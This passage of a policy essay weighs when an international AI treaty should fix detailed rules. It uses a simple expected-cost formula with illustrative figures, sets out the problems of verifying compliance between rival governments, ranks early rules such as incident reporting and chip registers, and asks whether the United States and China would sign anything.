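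Progress could also speed up. METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research and saw no bottleneck that would stop the process.

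These figures show that negotiators would be regulating quite different systems at the end of their talks from those they knew at the beginning. None of the figures measures danger, since a model that can work on its own for a month is not necessarily a hundred times more dangerous than one that can work for a few hours.

### Verification between rivals

Rival governments also have a reason to want detailed rules early. A government that gives up a valuable AI project will want to know that its competitors have done the same, and general duties can't provide that assurance. Scher and colleagues made verification a key part of their draft because the parties do not trust each other. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites the secret Soviet biological weapons programme as a warning.

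Delay can also make verification harder, because inspectors would have to find every chip sold before tracking began, and that number grows each year without a register.

Uppsala University (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing in a commentary on military AI that verification requires "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability", and that this moment passed soon after the Cold War. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

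The two views can be reconciled. Rivals need inspections because they distrust each other, but letting inspectors in takes a little trust. The Soviet Union and the United States accepted on-site inspections in their 1987 missile treaty, while they were still adversaries. They probably did so more out of fear of the weapons than out of goodwill, so governments might accept inspections of AI if they came to fear it enough.

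Inspectors would need workable methods when that happened. Negotiators tested chemical inspections before adopting the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments could run similar trials in data centres now without a framework convention, although one could provide money and a place to compare results.

### Weighing early harm against a bad rule

Whether to write a detailed rule now depends on the rule. As a rough guide, states should commit to the detail now if

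*pH > qC*

Here *p* is the chance that harm occurs before a protocol could bind anyone, *H* is the harm that an early rule would avoid, *q* is the chance that the rule turns out to be wrong, and *C* is the harm from being stuck with it. The figures below are invented to illustrate the comparison and are not estimates of AI risk.

Suppose *p* is 0.2, *H* is 100, *q* is 0.5 and *C* is 20. Waiting then has an expected cost of 0.2 × 100 = 20, and committing has an expected cost of 0.5 × 20 = 10. States should write the rule now, even though it is as likely to be wrong as right. Changing *p* and *C* can reverse the answer:

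| *p* | *C* | Cost of waiting (*pH*) | Cost of committing (*qC*) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 20 | 10 | Detail now |
| 0.1 | 20 | 10 | 10 | Equal |
| 0.05 | 20 | 5 | 10 | Wait |
| 0.2 | 40 | 20 | 20 | Equal |
| 0.2 | 60 | 20 | 30 | Wait |
| 0.05 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | Detail now |

The last row shows that if states can correct a bad rule within months, a mistake does them little damage, and a 5% chance of early harm is enough to justify acting.

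The chance of early harm depends on how long the protocol takes. If the risk is a constant *r* a year and the wait is *t* years, then

*p = 1 − (1 − r)^t*

At an assumed annual probability of 3%, *p* is about 7% for a wait of two and a half years and 26% for a wait of ten. With the original values of *H*, *q* and *C*, the break-even point is 10%. States should therefore wait if they expect a protocol as quickly as the Montreal Protocol, but not if they expect it to take as long as the first biodiversity protocol. Much of the disagreement about AI treaties may come from different guesses about how long a protocol would take.

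The formula is generous to early action in one respect. It assumes that an early rule prevents the harm even if the rule turns out to be wrong, for example because it is stricter than necessary. But a rule can also be wrong because it regulates the wrong thing and prevents nothing. In that case states should commit only if

*p(1 − q)H > qC*

With the original figures, both sides now equal 10, so acting early no longer has an advantage. A misdirected rule could even do harm by leading governments to think they had dealt with the problem.

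How long the detailed treaty would take to negotiate also matters. If it took as long as concluding a convention and then a protocol, the "early" rule would come no sooner, and *H* would be zero. The law of the sea talks suggest this is a real risk. A government that insists on settling every detail first may wait as long as it would under a framework, without even general duties in force in the meantime.

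For people who put a very high value on *H*, such as those who think AI could cause human extinction, almost any *p* justifies acting now. They should consider *C* just as carefully, because a mistaken halt lasting decades might prevent a great deal of medical and scientific progress. An extreme *H* is a good reason to write a rule early and also to make it easy to correct.

### Which AI rules should come first

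Nobody can put real numbers on most of these quantities, but a rough ranking is possible:

| Issue | Harm if states wait for a protocol | Cost of a wrong rule | When to write the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of serious incidents | Other governments miss early signs of danger | Low | Now |
| Registers of large chip clusters | Untracked chips accumulate | Moderate | Now |
| Testing of advanced models | Companies use or release dangerous models without adequate tests | Low if methods are in an annex | Duty now, methods in an annex |
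| Limits on the most dangerous systems | Possibly catastrophic and irreversible | High | Ban now, figures in an annex |
| Labels for AI-generated media | Serious, but national laws can help | Moderate | Later |
| Compensation for damage | National courts can hear many cases | Moderate to high | Later |
| Sharing computing power and income | Inequality grows gradually | Moderate | Later, by a fixed date |
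| Treatment of possibly sentient AI | Unknown | High, as no test exists | Later |

Incident reporting is the easiest case. If the form requires the wrong information, officials waste some time and the parties change the form. The reports would also help governments estimate the risk that all the other rules depend on. The main difficulty is that a government may hide an incident that reveals a military project, so a reporting duty without checks would probably miss some of the worst cases.

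A treaty could require developers to test advanced models before using them internally as well as before releasing them. But the tests would soon become too easy, so they belong in an annex that a technical body can update. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that inspectors can verify and independently audit.

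Limits on the most dangerous systems are the hardest case because both *H* and *C* may be very large. A general ban with adjustable figures, or a date by which states must renew the limits, would make a mistake less harmful, though a major power might wait for the limits to expire. The choice depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is in the next few years, and experts disagree widely about that.

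Some rules can be postponed without making AI less safe, but postponing them may not be politically feasible. Developing countries would not let the Pandemic Agreement open for signature until governments had settled how to share its benefits, and they could take the same position on AI. Postponing rules on compensation is also risky, since the compensation protocol to the hazardous waste treaty has never entered into force. A deadline in the main treaty would at least oblige governments to negotiate both sets of rules.

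States could put the early rules in urgent protocols, as Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose, or in the main text of a hybrid convention, as Villalobos and Maas prefer. Reluctant states would find it easier to join a convention that leaves these rules to protocols, because they could stay out of the protocols.

### Whether the United States and China would sign anything

Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that technology leaders' warnings about AI make international legal efforts to regulate it urgent. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the organisation that inspects chemical weapons, point out that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

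The examples are encouraging, but they don't support a single design. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on inspections, while the WHO's rules on outbreaks rely mostly on governments' own reports.

Others doubt that any binding treaty between the United States and China is possible now. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, compares two attempts at nuclear control. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded in 1968 because both superpowers were by then vulnerable to each other's weapons and wanted to stop other countries from acquiring them. Boudreaux and colleagues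 think an AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what "AI stability" would mean and see a benefit in mutual restraint.

The politics of 2026 give this view some support. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the United States and China as moving further apart, and the White House rejects global governance of AI. China might also see a limit on training as a way to preserve the American lead, much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

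Some sceptics would rely on deterrence instead. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, whose proposal Hatz's review also covers, suggested "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power could sabotage the other's attempt to dominate through superintelligence. The threat of sabotage might discourage both from trying. But each side would have to notice a dangerous project in time and judge it correctly, and a mistake could start a war. Detecting and judging such projects is also the hardest part of verifying a treaty.

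*America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, offers a hopeful view, listing dangers that would threaten both countries, including biological weapons and unpredictable autonomous systems. Shared danger is a better basis for an agreement than shared values, though each government may still see falling behind the other as the greater danger.

The feasibility objection applies to both designs. A framework convention would be easier for the two powers to sign, but they would probably refuse a protocol for the same reasons they refuse limits today. If the objection is right, other states can expect at most a narrow agreement for now, such as the deal with China on AI incidents that the United States has said it would consider. They could also agree on testing among themselves and require it of companies that want to sell in their markets.

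Attitudes can change quickly, however. Hatz cites Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe's study of the years 1944 to 1951, when the shock of the atomic bomb led governments to discuss proposals that would normally have seemed naive. The opportunity soon passed, partly because of the emerging Cold War. If a serious AI accident created a similar opening, governments would have little time to write a treaty from scratch. Detailed drafts and tested inspection methods would then help, even if neither the United States nor China would accept them today.
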